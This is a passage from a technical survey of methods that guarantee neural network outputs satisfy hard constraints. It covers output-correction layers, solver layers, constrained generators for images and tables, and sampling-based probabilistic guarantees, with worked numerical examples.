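An early layer of this kind for "or" rules comes from Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, in *MultiplexNet*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2022. They first rewrite the rule as a list of alternatives, each consisting of linear conditions joined by "and". Every alternative then gets its own formula that turns any raw output into one that satisfies it. For the rule "y ≥ 2 or y ≤ −2" and a raw output r, the two formulas are

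$$2+g(r)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -2-g(-r),\qquad\text{where } g(z)=\log(1+e^z)$$

Since g is always positive, the first result is always above 2 and the second is always below −2. A raw output of 0.5 becomes 2.97 or −2.47. The network also learns a probability for each alternative. Training computes the loss for every alternative and weights it by that alternative's probability, so gradient descent can improve both the outputs and the choice between alternatives. The formulas also change raw outputs that already satisfied the rule (3 becomes 5.05), but the network trains with the formulas in place and learns to compensate.

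The guarantee is exact and doesn't depend on how well the network has learned. Hoernle and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes of photographs fall into 20 groups, such as trees. The rule required at least one group to receive a fixed minimum share of the total probability.

| Training | Rule satisfied | Correct group | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 84.0% | 75.0% |
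| DL2's penalty | 85.8% | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| MultiplexNet | 100% | 85.4% | 74.4% |

The rule doesn't require the favoured group to be the right one. MultiplexNet always picks a group with confidence, so it gives a confident wrong answer for the 14.6 per cent of images where it picks the wrong group. For a security system, this could be worse than an uncertain answer that a person then checks.

In another experiment, a network learned from a rule instead of labels. Each example consisted of four images of digits that spelled out a sum, such as 7, 5, 1 and 2 for 7 + 5 = 12. The rule listed all 100 possible sums of two digits. The network learned to recognise held-out digits with 97.5 per cent accuracy. Hoernle and colleagues took this figure from the five runs with the lowest validation loss, because the results depended heavily on the random starting weights.

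The list of alternatives can become very long. If a path has to pass each of 20 obstacles on the left or the right, there are 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, and each needs its own formula. Hoernle and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method also accepts only linear conditions, so it can't handle curved rules like the disc.

### A solver inside the network

*Learning Modulo Theories* (Fredrikson, Lu and colleagues, 2023) puts the SMT solver Z3 into a network layer called SMTLayer. The layer treats each number from the network as true if it is positive and false otherwise. It inserts these values into a formula written by the designer and uses Z3 to find outputs that make the formula true. For example, if the network reads two handwritten digits, the formula can contain the rules of addition, and the layer returns the sum.

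The formula can use anything Z3 supports, including non-linear arithmetic and text, as long as only true-or-false values pass between the layer and the network. If the network's values contradict the formula, one version of the layer returns zeros. Another uses MaxSMT to keep the values the network predicts with the most confidence, and always returns an output that satisfies the formula. Fredrikson and colleagues point out that such an output is valid but not necessarily correct, since the network may misread a 4 as a 6 and the layer will then add the wrong digits.

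Training through such a layer is difficult because small changes in the network's numbers usually don't change any signs, so the layer's output stays the same and the gradient is zero. Fredrikson and colleagues replace this gradient with a signal from the solver. When the output is wrong, Z3 looks for a set of input values that can't all be right given the correct output, and training pushes each of them to change.

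Suppose the images show 3 and 4, but the network reads 3 and 6, which are 0011 and 0110 in binary. These add up to 9, but the label is 7. For a sum of 7, exactly one of the two last digits must be 1, so nothing carries over and the next digits can't both be 1. Here they are both 1, and Z3 can return that pair as the conflict. Training then pushes both towards 0, although the network read the 3 correctly. Over many examples such mistakes can cancel out, because the 3 will appear in other sums. Fredrikson and colleagues prove that a version of the signal based on MaxSMT leads to the best solution under restrictive conditions. One condition is that the learning problem is convex, which is not the case for deep networks.

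The layer helped most when the training data lacked much of the information in the formula. When the training examples contained only pairs of equal digits, the network with the layer got 98.1 per cent of the sums right on a test set with all possible pairs, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary network. With all pairs in the training data, the layer made almost no difference (98.5 against 98.3 per cent). On Sudoku puzzles made of handwritten digits, the network with the layer completed 79.1 per cent of the boards correctly, and the ordinary network completed none.

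In one test, solving equations such as ax + b = c from pictures, the layer didn't help when the network received the whole equation as one picture. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent with or without the layer, compared with 98.2 per cent when the network received the symbols separately. The network had learned which symbols tended to occur together in training, so it passed the wrong values to the solver, even though the solver's formula was correct.

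### Moving to the nearest allowed point

For convex rules, the natural correction is projection, which replaces the raw output with the nearest allowed one. For the disc, this means dividing any output outside it by its distance from the centre, so (0.9, 0.9) becomes about (0.707, 0.707). Most rules have no such formula for the projection.

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) computes the projection by splitting the rule into two parts that are easier to handle separately. If the rule consists of linear equations and inequalities, the method adds a variable for each inequality, equal to its left-hand side. All the equations together then describe a flat surface, and the inequalities become limits on the added variables, which form a box. Finding the nearest point on the surface takes a matrix multiplication, and finding the nearest point in the box takes only clipping. The layer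 alternates between these two steps, using a standard scheme that makes their answers converge to the allowed point nearest the raw output. Similar splits work for discs and many other convex shapes.

The layer requires the set of allowed outputs to be convex and nonempty for every input. The convergence proof also assumes that some point satisfies the inequalities strictly. In practice, the layer stops after a fixed number of iterations. For linear constraints, its output satisfies the equations up to rounding error but may violate the inequalities slightly.

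Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on optimisation problems with up to 1,000 outputs, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. They counted an answer as correct if it broke no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective was within 5 per cent of the best possible. After 50 passes through the training data, Πnet answered the vast majority of the test problems correctly. DC3, an earlier method that corrects outputs by gradient steps, still broke the constraints on the large problems after 1,000 passes, by amounts that Grontas and colleagues consider unacceptable for any meaningful application. A general-purpose projection layer took about 14 hours to train on those problems.

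Grontas and colleagues also used Πnet to plan the movements of groups of vehicles, with as many as 9,000 variables and constraints. The plans respect limits on each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, but the constraints don't prevent collisions. Keeping two vehicles apart requires a non-convex constraint, like staying outside a disc, which they leave to future work.

### Following the tangent

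HardNet++, which Goertzen and colleagues published in April 2026, no longer requires the constraints to be convex. It accepts any differentiable constraints, including equations, and corrects the output in repeated steps. Each step replaces the curved constraints with linear approximations at the current point and moves the output towards a point that satisfies those approximations.

For the disc and the raw output (0.9, 0.9), the sum of squares is 1.62, so the excess is 0.62. The slope of the sum of squares is (1.8, 1.8), whose squared length is 6.48. In its simplest form, the step subtracts 0.62 / 6.48 times the slope, or about 0.172 from each coordinate. The new point is (0.728, 0.728) and the excess is 0.059. A second step reduces the excess to 0.0008. The excess never reaches zero, because the tangent lies outside the disc except where it touches the edge. In exact arithmetic, the excess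 left after each step equals the squared length of that step.

HardNet++ doesn't use quite this step. Writing J for the table of slopes, with one row per constraint, and r for the violations, its update is

$$y_{k+1}=y_k-J^\top(JJ^\top+\varepsilon I)^{-1}r(y_k)$$

where I is the identity matrix. With one constraint, the damping term ε simply adds to the 6.48. Goertzen and colleagues set ε to 0.3 in their experiment, which makes progress on the disc slower:

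| Excess after | No damping | ε = 0.3 | ε = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 step | 0.059 | 0.082 | 0.26 |
| 2 steps | 0.0008 | 0.0066 | 0.12 |
| 3 steps | 0.0000002 | 0.0005 | 0.055 |

Damping helps when the output has to stay *outside* the disc. Suppose the raw output is (0.01, 0), almost at the centre. The slope there is nearly zero, so the undamped step overshoots to about (50, 0). With ε = 0.3, the output moves to (0.08, 0), then (0.55, 0), then (1.06, 0), which is outside the disc and satisfies the rule exactly. Damping also helps when there are several constraints. Without it, a step may move the output only parallel to the boundaries of constraints that already hold, which can keep the output from ever reaching the allowed region.

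Goertzen and colleagues prove that the total violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, so it eventually falls below any tolerance. They assume, among other things, that the slope of the violation is never zero where the rule is broken. When the rule is to stay outside the disc, this assumption is false at the disc's centre, where the slope is zero in every direction, so HardNet++ would leave an output of (0, 0) in the middle of the obstacle.

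The theorem also assumes that ε is more than L/2, where L measures how quickly the slope of the violation can change. For the disc and this starting point, L is 7.72, so ε must be above 3.86. The last column of the table uses an ε that meets this condition, and the method then takes nine steps to get as far as the undamped method gets in two. The method works well here with ε = 0.3, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

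The same gap seems to affect the published experiment, in which a network plans ten steps for a small vehicle that must avoid an elliptical obstacle. The plan has 50 variables and 80 constraints. The equations of motion subtract each state from the next, which by itself makes L at least 2 if the equations are entered as printed. The theorem would then require ε above 1. Goertzen and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 500 steps, so the evidence that the method works here comes from the test results.

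Over 100 starting positions, the plans were on average 1.4 per cent worse than those of a conventional solver, compared with 13.6 per cent for DC3 and 24.8 per cent for a penalty. The largest violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.006, against 0.066 for DC3. But the largest error in the equations of motion was 0.058, while DC3 satisfied the equations exactly. With such an error, the vehicle won't quite follow the planned path, so its distance from the obstacle will differ slightly from the plan.

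A margin solves the problem of tolerance for inequalities. If the correction for the thrust limit aims for a sum of squares of at most 0.99, two undamped steps from (0.9, 0.9) bring the sum to 0.991, which is below the true limit of 1. Equations allow no margin, because aiming to either side of the required value violates them.

### Exact corrections for separate regions

In *ShardNet* (June 2026), Chung and Kousik object that methods like HardNet++ only approach the allowed set, so small violations can still occur. Their layer avoids these violations when the allowed outputs form a union of flat-sided convex regions. The regions can depend on the input and don't have to touch.

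The layer first rules out any region that is empty for the current input. If the raw output lies in one of the remaining regions, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise a second network, the classifier, estimates the distance to each remaining region, and the layer moves the output to the nearest point of the region with the smallest estimated distance. Finding that point is a quadratic program, which a solver can solve to within a very small numerical tolerance.

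If at least one region is non-empty for every input, the output always lies in an allowed region, even if the classifier is inaccurate. A wrong estimate only sends the output to a region farther away than necessary. Without the classifier, the layer would have to compute the distance to every region to find the nearest.

Chung and Kousik tested this on a simple moving object that must stay within a safe set of positions and speeds. The constraint applies to the object's next state, but the network chooses an action. Because the equations of motion are piecewise linear, Chung and Kousik could work backwards from the safe states to find which actions are safe in the current state. These safe actions again form a union of flat-sided regions.

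In the first test, the safe set consisted of two regions, and the network had to imitate a given controller as closely as possible. The imitation error was 0.3 for ShardNet and 0.8 for an earlier method that repairs the network's weights. Ignoring safety reduced the error almost to zero but produced many unsafe states. In a harder test, another network, with a single hidden layer of 64 units, defined the safe set. It split the allowed states and actions into between 5,325 and 13,251 regions, depending on how Chung and Kousik had trained it. All the simulated journeys were safe when they had first verified that the object could always remain in the set. Without that check, 0.67 per cent of journeys broke the safety rule and 0.17 per cent reached a state with no allowed action, so a system that might reach such states needs a backup controller.

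Flat-sided regions can also approximate curved ones. A regular octagon with its corners on the edge of the disc lies entirely inside it, so a layer that keeps the drone's commands within the octagon guarantees the thrust limit but excludes 10 per cent of the allowed area. If outputs must stay outside the disc, the octagon must enclose it. An output is outside that octagon exactly when it lies beyond at least one of the eight sides, so the allowed outputs form eight overlapping regions. For a plan with ten positions, choosing a side at each position gives 8¹⁰ combinations, or about a billion. ShardNet has so far handled only problems with a few dimensions.

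### Slower predictions and missing gradients

MultiplexNet's formulas add almost no prediction time unless there are very many alternatives. The other layers solve a problem for every input. HardNet++ solves a system of 80 equations in each of its 500 steps. With general-purpose methods, a single step takes several times as much arithmetic as running the planning network, and Goertzen and colleagues give no running times. SMTLayer made each training pass about ten times slower for the digit sums and about 45 times slower on the full Sudoku data (1,199 seconds instead of 27). Πnet was only a little slower than DC3 at prediction and much faster than a conventional solver. These differences may determine which rules a controller can enforce when it has to react within milliseconds.

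Correcting the output by projection can also stop gradient descent from learning. If the rule keeps both outputs between −1 and 1, projection turns the raw output (3, 2) into (1, 1). If the right answer is (0.5, 0.5), the output is still wrong, but a small change to the raw output in any direction still gives (1, 1). The gradient of the loss is therefore zero, and the network learns nothing from this example. DL2's penalty has zero gradient once the rule holds, whereas here the ordinary loss has zero gradient while the raw output is far outside the allowed set.

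On the disc, only part of the gradient disappears. The correction maps the raw outputs (0.9, 0.9) and (9, 9) to the same point, (0.707, 0.707), so training can't move the raw output straight inwards. It can still move the output sideways, but the gradient in that direction shrinks with distance from the centre, to 79 per cent of its normal size at (0.9, 0.9) and 8 per cent at (9, 9). A small penalty on the distance between the raw and corrected outputs restores the missing gradient, but the penalty's weight needs tuning.

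Another limitation of ShardNet is that its gradient passes only through the region the layer selected. The gradient therefore doesn't indicate whether the car would do better by passing on the other side. MultiplexNet provides this information because it computes the loss for every alternative during training.

Adding the layer only after training would keep the gradients intact, but training would not account for how the layer changes the network's outputs. Grontas and colleagues advise against this because it can make training unstable or worsen the final results.

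## Image generators and other networks without a dense last layer

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data, such as photographs of people who don't exist. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the idea in 2014. As *A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains, a GAN consists of two networks that compete. The generator G turns a list z of random numbers, called noise, into a sample G(z). The discriminator D receives a sample and estimates the probability that it is real. For a real example x and a generated one, their usual losses are

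$$L_D=-\log D(x)-\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big),\qquad L_G=-\log D(G(z))$$

Training alternates between a step that lowers the loss of the discriminator, D, and a step that lowers the loss of the generator, G. If D gives a generated picture a probability of 0.1 of being real, G's loss is 2.3. If D gives it 0.5, G's loss is 0.69. As D gets better at telling generated pictures from real ones, training uses D's gradient to adjust G so that its pictures become more convincing.

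Ashok and colleagues excluded image-generating GANs because GDSolver assumes a dense last layer, but the lack of one is only a small part of the difficulty.

### The last layer of an image generator

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, a standard design for image generators. According to *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), its generator uses transposed convolutions with no dense layers after them, and applies tanh to its output, which puts every pixel value between −1 and 1.

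A transposed convolution multiplies each incoming feature by a small table of weights, the kernel, and adds the result to a patch of the output. It uses the same kernel at every position, and the patches overlap. For example, take a one-dimensional "image" with two features, 1 and 2, and a kernel with two weights. The three outputs before tanh are

$$w_1,\qquad 2w_1+w_2,\qquad 2w_2$$

The outputs share the same two weights, but each output is linear in them. Suppose no pixel may be brighter than 0.5. Because tanh is an increasing function, every output before tanh must then be at most 0.549. With weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the middle output is 0.8, and lowering both weights by 0.084 brings it within the limit. A solver can handle these constraints as it does those of a dense layer. GDSolver allows only piecewise-linear or softmax functions after the last layer, but tanh also works for limits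 on single pixels.

Tanh does matter for limits on several pixels together. For example, the output pairs (0, 2) and (1, 1) have the same sum before tanh, but their average brightness after tanh is 0.48 and 0.76, respectively. A rule about average brightness is therefore not linear in the weights.

The sizes of the layers matter more. The DCGAN tutorial from PyTorch uses colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. In a common version of the generator, the first layer produces 512 channels of 4 by 4 values, and Educative's *Introduction to Deep Convolutional GANs* notes that the number of channels halves each time the image size doubles. The last layer therefore receives 64 channels. It has no biases and uses a 4-by-4 kernel for each pair of input and output channels. The table compares this layer with a dense layer that turns 128 features into scores for ten classes.

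| | Dense layer | Convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown weights and biases | 1,290 | 3,072 |
| Outputs per image | 10 | 12,288 |
| Outputs for 32 images | 320 | 393,216 |
| Unknowns that affect each output | 129 | up to 256 |

Weight sharing keeps the number of unknowns small. A dense layer between the same features and pixels would have about 805 million weights. But with sharing, each weight has to work for many pixels. The kernel moves two pixels at a time, so the layer acts as 12 formulas, one for each colour and each position in a 2-by-2 block of pixels. Each formula has 256 weights and produces 32,768 output values across 32 images.

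GDSolver's regression constraints would require every one of those outputs to move closer to its target. In the dense layer, each output has 129 unknowns and only 32 examples, so a solution is plausible. The convolutional layer has 128 pixels for every weight. If the pixels' errors were random and independent, a solution would almost never exist once the pixels outnumbered the weights by much more than two to one. Neighbouring pixels have related errors, so this estimate doesn't strictly apply, but the solver would probably have to minimise the total error or work on a small sample of pixels.

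That would be enough for some networks. A network that labels each pixel of a street scene as road, car or pavement may also end in a convolution, and its training data include the right label for every pixel.

### No right answer for the solver to aim at

GDSolver's constraints compare each output with a target, but a GAN has no labels that specify the right picture for each noise vector. Assigning a training photograph to each noise vector would teach the generator to reproduce those photographs. Some other image generators, such as variational autoencoders (VAEs), do have targets. A VAE compresses each training example into a short code and learns to reconstruct the example from it, so the target is the example itself.

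The solver could try to raise the discriminator's score instead. But the discriminator is a deep network, so a MILP would need binary variables for its hidden units on every image, which is what made training whole networks with solvers impractical. An exact solution could also harm training. The generator's loss against a fixed discriminator is lowest when it turns every noise vector into the image the discriminator rates highest, and that solution becomes useless once the discriminator adapts. Gradient descent takes only a small step before the discriminator changes. To do the same, GDSolver would need a tight limit on how far it could move the weights.

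A rule for a generator has to hold for every noise vector. The noise usually follows a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, so methods that compute bounds over a box would first have to restrict the noise to a finite range.

Rules about what a picture shows, such as "no face has three eyes", are also hard to guarantee because no pixel represents an eye. A proof could only be about what a second network recognises as an eye. DeepSaDe had the same problem with objects in front of a car.

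Solvers have other roles in training generators. In *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network*, Upreti and Belle (2026) review earlier work on GANs with constraints, including constrained adversarial networks (CANs), which use constraint solvers during training to penalise invalid samples, and GenCO, which builds an optimisation procedure into the generator so that each output is feasible. Their review doesn't mention a method in which a solver sets the generator's weights.

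### Logic as a penalty in a GAN

Upreti and Belle's own method, LTN-GAN, adds a penalty to the generator's loss. Each rule gets a truth value between 0 and 1 for a batch of generated samples, and the penalty is 1 minus the weighted average of these values:

$$L_G=\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda L_{\text{logic}}+\beta L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the ordinary GAN loss, and the last is an extra loss for particular tasks, such as producing the requested digit.

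In one test, the rules required every generated point to lie near one of four centres on a grid and each of the four cells to contain at least one point. The second rule applies to a whole batch, so a layer that corrects one sample at a time can't enforce it. Without the penalty, 607 of 1,000 points landed in the target areas, and with it all 1,000 did. But a measure of how well the points covered the grid fell from 0.745 to 0.638, and to 0.179 in a variant that introduced the logic faster. Despite the abstract's claim that LTN-GAN improves diversity, the grid results support the concession in the paper's discussion that enforcing rules often reduces it.

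In another test, the generator had to place points on two concentric rings and none in the "dead zone" between them. The ordinary GAN put no points on the outer ring. LTN-GAN put 291 on the inner ring and 188 on the outer one, and its score for avoiding the dead zone rose from 0.462 to 0.958. Training alone can't make that score perfect, because the generator's output varies continuously with the noise and, as with the sushi rankings, can't jump from one ring to the other. Training can make points in the dead zone rare, but the generator could eliminate them only by leaving one of the rings empty.

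On MNIST, the rules were about image content, and small networks trained alongside the generator classified whether a picture showed a particular digit. Based on these networks' outputs, the rules were almost fully satisfied, with a truth value of 0.978, but the digit-recognition score rose only from 0.717 to 0.725. The test was a short demonstration with five training steps, and the results were reported without error margins, so the difference may be due to chance.

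Across the four data sets, the truth values ranged from 0.817 to 0.978. These values aren't the shares of samples that are valid, since a value of 0.9 could mean either that one sample in ten breaks a rule badly or that all of them satisfy it slightly less than fully.

### Correcting a table column by column

Guarantees are easier when each output is a named field, as in generators of artificial medical records or loan applications. Researchers use such data to supplement scarce records or avoid sharing real ones. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2025) lists requirements for the data that include agreement with known rules, resemblance to the real distribution, and diversity. Of the 35 methods in the survey's overview, only two guarantee that the data obey the rules.

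The earlier of the two is a constraint layer that Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, placed between the generator and the discriminator. It accepts linear inequalities between columns. Suppose that $x_1$ is a patient's highest recorded haemoglobin level and $x_2$ the lowest, and that the rules are

$$x_1\ge x_2,\qquad x_2>5$$

Before training starts, the program works backwards through the columns and derives what the rules imply for earlier columns. Some value of $x_2$ can satisfy both rules only if $x_1 > 5$ (the 5 is only for illustration), so the program adds that condition as a rule. This step, called Fourier–Motzkin elimination, pairs every lower limit on a column with every upper limit on it and keeps what each pair implies.

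For each generated record, the layer then goes forwards:

1. It moves $x_1$ to the nearest value above 5, if it isn't there already.
2. It moves $x_2$ to the nearest value that is above 5 and no higher than the new $x_1$.

If "above 5" means at least 5.1, the record (7, 3) becomes (7, 5.1), and (3, 3) becomes (5.1, 5.1). Without the derived rule, the layer would leave the second record's $x_1$ at 3, and there would then be no possible value for $x_2$.

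The order of the columns determines which one the layer changes. In the record (6, 8), the lowest level, $x_2$, is above the highest, $x_1$. The layer changes the record to (6, 6) if $x_1$ comes first and to (8, 8) if $x_2$ does. Stoian and colleagues therefore let the user choose the order, but prefer to preserve the columns that the generator already imitates well.

The paper proves that every corrected record satisfies the rules, whatever the generator's weights, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. For strict rules such as $x_2 > 5$, the paper sets the extra step to the "minimum representable positive float". Taken literally, that step is too small, because a computer that adds it to 5 rounds the result back to 5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next representable number after 5 is about 0.0000005 higher.

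Ordinary generators often break such rules. Stoian and colleagues trained five well-known generators on six data sets with up to 31 rules each. In 16 of the 30 combinations, more than half of the generated records broke at least one rule. For intensive-care records, between 78 and 99.9 per cent did. With the constraint layer, no generated record broke a rule in any combination, and generating 1,000 records usually took at most 0.03 seconds longer.

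The corrected data were also slightly more useful for training classifiers. When classifiers were trained on generated records and tested on real ones, their F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) changed by between −0.001 and +0.065, averaged over the data sets. Adding the layer only after training also guaranteed that the data satisfied the rules, but usually improved data quality less.

Classifiers could still tell generated records from real ones when the generator was constrained to obey the rules. Their average F1 score was between 0.87 and 0.93 for the constrained generators, compared with between 0.87 and 0.95 for the ordinary ones.

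### Rules with "or"

*Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) presents the second layer that gives a guarantee, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL). It accepts constraints that combine linear inequalities in any way using "and", "or" and "not", so the allowed records can form separate regions.

Suppose a generator produces records for testing the access controller, each with an authentication strength s and a score f, and the rule is "s > 0.2 or f ≤ 0". The record s = 0.1, f = 0.3 breaks this rule. If s comes first in the order, the layer keeps s and lowers f to 0. If f comes first, the layer keeps f and raises s to just above 0.2. Both results satisfy the rule, but the first describes a weakly authenticated user whom the system refuses, and the second describes a better authenticated user whom it admits.

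Once the earlier columns have their values, each "or" rule blocks at most one interval of the current column. If a value must lie between 1 and 10 but not between 4 and 7, the layer moves 5 to 4, 6 to 7, and 12 to 10. Stoian and Giunchiglia extended Fourier–Motzkin elimination to "or" rules so that later columns will still have an allowed value. The number of derived rules can grow very quickly in the worst case, but the program derives them only once, before training.

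One of the data sets contains house sales, with rules such as a price above $400,000 in zip codes 98004 and 98005. Every record produced by the five ordinary generators broke at least one rule. The earlier constraint layer can enforce only the rules without "or". The violation rate with that layer was still between 2.6 and 100 per cent, depending on the generator, while with DRL it was zero.

An alternative is to discard invalid records, but on the house data this didn't produce enough valid ones even in 24 hours. Where it did produce enough, classifiers trained on the remaining records had a lower F1 score than those trained on the unfiltered data in 17 of 20 comparisons. Records that pass the filter may still differ from real data, for example because one kind of patient is missing.

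DRL raised the F1 score in 19 of the 20 comparisons, by up to 0.214. But most of the benefit may come from simple rules. DRL's F1 score was higher than the earlier layer's in 13 of 20 cases, and two other measures of usefulness did not differ significantly between the two layers.

### Equations

An equation is harder for a generator to satisfy by chance, because a random point almost never lies exactly on a line. The constraint layer can also enforce equations, but it may do so badly. If the pixel values of an image must have a fixed sum and there are no other limits, the layer changes only the last pixel to make up the whole difference. In an MNIST image, an average error of 0.01 per pixel would move the last pixel by 7.84, although pixel values normally run from 0 to 1.

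Li, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, change the distribution before drawing a sample from it. Their method suits models whose output is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, where Σ records how uncertain each value is and how the values vary together. If the samples must satisfy Ax = k, the distribution of the allowed samples is also normal, with the mean

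$$\bar\mu=\mu+\Sigma A^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(k-A\mu)$$

Suppose two values must add up to zero, both have a mean of 1, and their variances are 4 and 1. The formula gives (−0.6, 0.6), so the more uncertain value changes four times as much. Moving the original mean to the nearest allowed point gives (0, 0). The constraint layer gives (1, −1), which is about a fifth as likely under the original distribution as (−0.6, 0.6).

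Training such a model with gradient descent also requires a gradient through the random sampling step. Li and colleagues draw an exact sample from the constrained distribution, but compute the gradient as if the sample were the distribution's mean. In their tests, this approximated the true gradient much better than the alternatives.

One experiment used MNIST images adjusted to have the same overall brightness. Three kinds of VAE violated this constraint in 29 to 38 per cent of their reconstructions. For the basic VAE, the constraint layer removed the violations but raised the reconstruction loss from 15.0 to 37.1. The new method also removed them and lowered the loss to 12.8.

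Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, broke the same rule in at least 99.9 per cent of the photographs they generated. The new method eliminated these violations and slightly improved the main measure of image quality on all four data sets, though a second measure got slightly worse on CIFAR-10. In the last step of a standard diffusion model, every pixel has the same variance, so the correction adds the same amount to each pixel.

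These experiments didn't include GANs. A GAN's generator turns each noise vector into one fixed image, so it has no normal distribution for the formula to correct. The brightness rule can be written in terms of pixel values, and Li and colleagues had altered the images to satisfy it. The experiments don't show how to enforce a rule about what an image depicts.

### Valid records with the wrong margins

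A generator of taxi records can place every drop-off after its pick-up, as required, and still produce trips that all last a millionth of a second. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (Upreti and Belle, August 2026) showed that constraint layers can cause this failure.

They call the amount by which a record satisfies a rule its margin, so the margin here is the length of the trip. To predict when a generator will get the margins wrong, they divide the spread of the columns by the spread of the margin:

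$$R=\frac{\text{largest standard deviation among the columns in the rule}}{\text{standard deviation of the margin}}$$

If pick-up times are spread evenly over a month, their standard deviation is about 8.7 days. If trip lengths have a standard deviation of ten minutes, R, the ratio of the two, is about 1,250. A discriminator that receives both times on the scale of a month can hardly detect a difference of ten minutes.

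A generator may therefore reproduce the spread of each column but miss the link between columns. About half of its drop-offs then come before the pick-up. A constraint layer added after training turns those into trips of almost no length, while most of the other trips last for days. If the layer is present during training, training no longer pushes the generator to put the times in the right order, and nearly every record ends up at the limit set by the constraint.

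Upreti and Belle's solution is to have the generator produce the margin directly. It outputs two free numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the program computes

$$\text{pick-up}=z_1,\qquad \text{drop-off}=z_1+\log(1+e^{z_2})$$

The added term is always positive, so the drop-off always comes after the pickup. The program also converts the real records into $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the discriminator compares these instead of the original times. Trip length then has its own column, on a scale the discriminator can detect. Someone who knows the data could get much the same effect by storing durations instead of drop-off times. The method does this automatically for any consistent set of linear inequalities and equations, using the same elimination as the constraint layer.

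The table shows how far the generated margins were from the real ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. All the records from both methods obeyed the rules.

| Data | R | KS distance, constraint layer | KS distance, new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular energies | 30,000 to 7 million | 1.000 | 0.040 |
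| Metal complexes | 23,000 | 1.000 | 0.045 |
| Chemical reactions | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.065 |
| Taxi trips | 3.6 to 1,100 | 0.574 | 0.099 |

Checks on individual columns did not reveal the problem. On two of the four data sets, the constraint layer even matched the individual columns better than the new method did.

Penalties failed for a related reason. A smooth penalty for putting two values in the wrong order has a useful slope only when the values are close together, which is true of only about one generated record in R. On the molecular energies, an ordinary generator ordered 49 per cent of the pairs correctly, and the best of three ways of adding an LTN penalty raised this to 58 per cent.

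The new coordinates do worse where the real data often lie exactly at the limit. A patient with a single blood test has the same highest and lowest haemoglobin level, but the added term is never zero. Using the new coordinates for every rule gave better margins than the constraint layer on one of the six data sets from the 2024 paper and worse margins on the other five. Upreti and Belle therefore use them only for continuous margins that an ordinary generator often gets wrong, and use the constraint layer for the rest. This combination was significantly better than the constraint layer alone on three data sets and about equal on the other three. It doesn't yet cover rules with "or" or non-linear rules.

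While preparing the comparison, they also found and fixed a bug in the elimination step of the constraint layer's published code. The theorem about the method doesn't cover bugs in the code that implements it, and the same is true of verifiers.

A generator that matches the margins can still fail to reproduce other features of the data. Coverage is the share of real records with a generated record nearby. For the chemical reactions, it rose from 0.05 with the constraint layer to 0.20 with the new coordinates, so four out of five real reactions still had no generated reaction nearby. For the taxi trips, it rose from 0.05 to 0.70.

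## What can be guaranteed with a stated probability

For most large networks nobody can prove a rule on every input. Someone who can describe how inputs arise may settle for a weaker claim, that the network rarely breaks the rule. Write V for the violation probability, the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution breaks the rule. The usual claim is

$$\Pr(V\le\varepsilon)\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

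V is at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ. ε bounds how often the network fails in use, and δ bounds the chance that the sample was misleading. V is fixed for a given network and distribution, so the randomness comes from the sample.

The choice of distribution matters as much as ε. With uniform inputs, the original access controller breaks its rule on 1.5 per cent of all requests but on 7.5 per cent of the weakly authenticated ones. If only one request in a thousand were weakly authenticated, a controller that admitted them all would have a V of 0.1 per cent over all requests. Sampling from the condition region alone is usually better.

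### Testing a finished network

Draw n inputs independently from the distribution and check the rule on each. If V is greater than ε, each draw obeys the rule with probability below 1 − ε, so all n obey it with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A test with no violations therefore supports the claim if

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le\delta$$

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, 1,375 draws are enough. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network, the number of inputs or the form of the rule, because the tester only has to run the network and check its output.

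Small samples give much weaker guarantees. Ten uniform draws from the access controller's condition region would have a 46 per cent chance of missing every violation. Higher confidence requires few extra draws, since a δ of one in a billion takes only 2,062. Reducing ε adds far more, and an ε of 0.0001 takes about 138,000 draws.

Demanding no violations at all can reject a good network. One that breaks the rule on one input in 1,000 passes the test with 1,375 draws only a quarter of the time. The tester can instead decide beforehand to allow up to k violations, and choose n so that

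$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}\le\delta$$

With 3,260 draws, the tester can allow up to nine violations and still make the same claim, and the same network passes more than 99 per cent of the time.

### Why training inputs don't count

This calculation assumes that the network was fixed before anyone drew the inputs, but training chooses weights that satisfy the rule at inputs already drawn. For example, the controller refuses all three weakly authenticated requests from the discussion of penalties, so retesting on them would always succeed, even though V would still be 7.5 per cent.

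If developers find a violation and correct the network, they also cannot reuse the same 1,375 inputs to test it, because those inputs have become training data. They need to draw new inputs and divide δ among all the attempts they intend to make.

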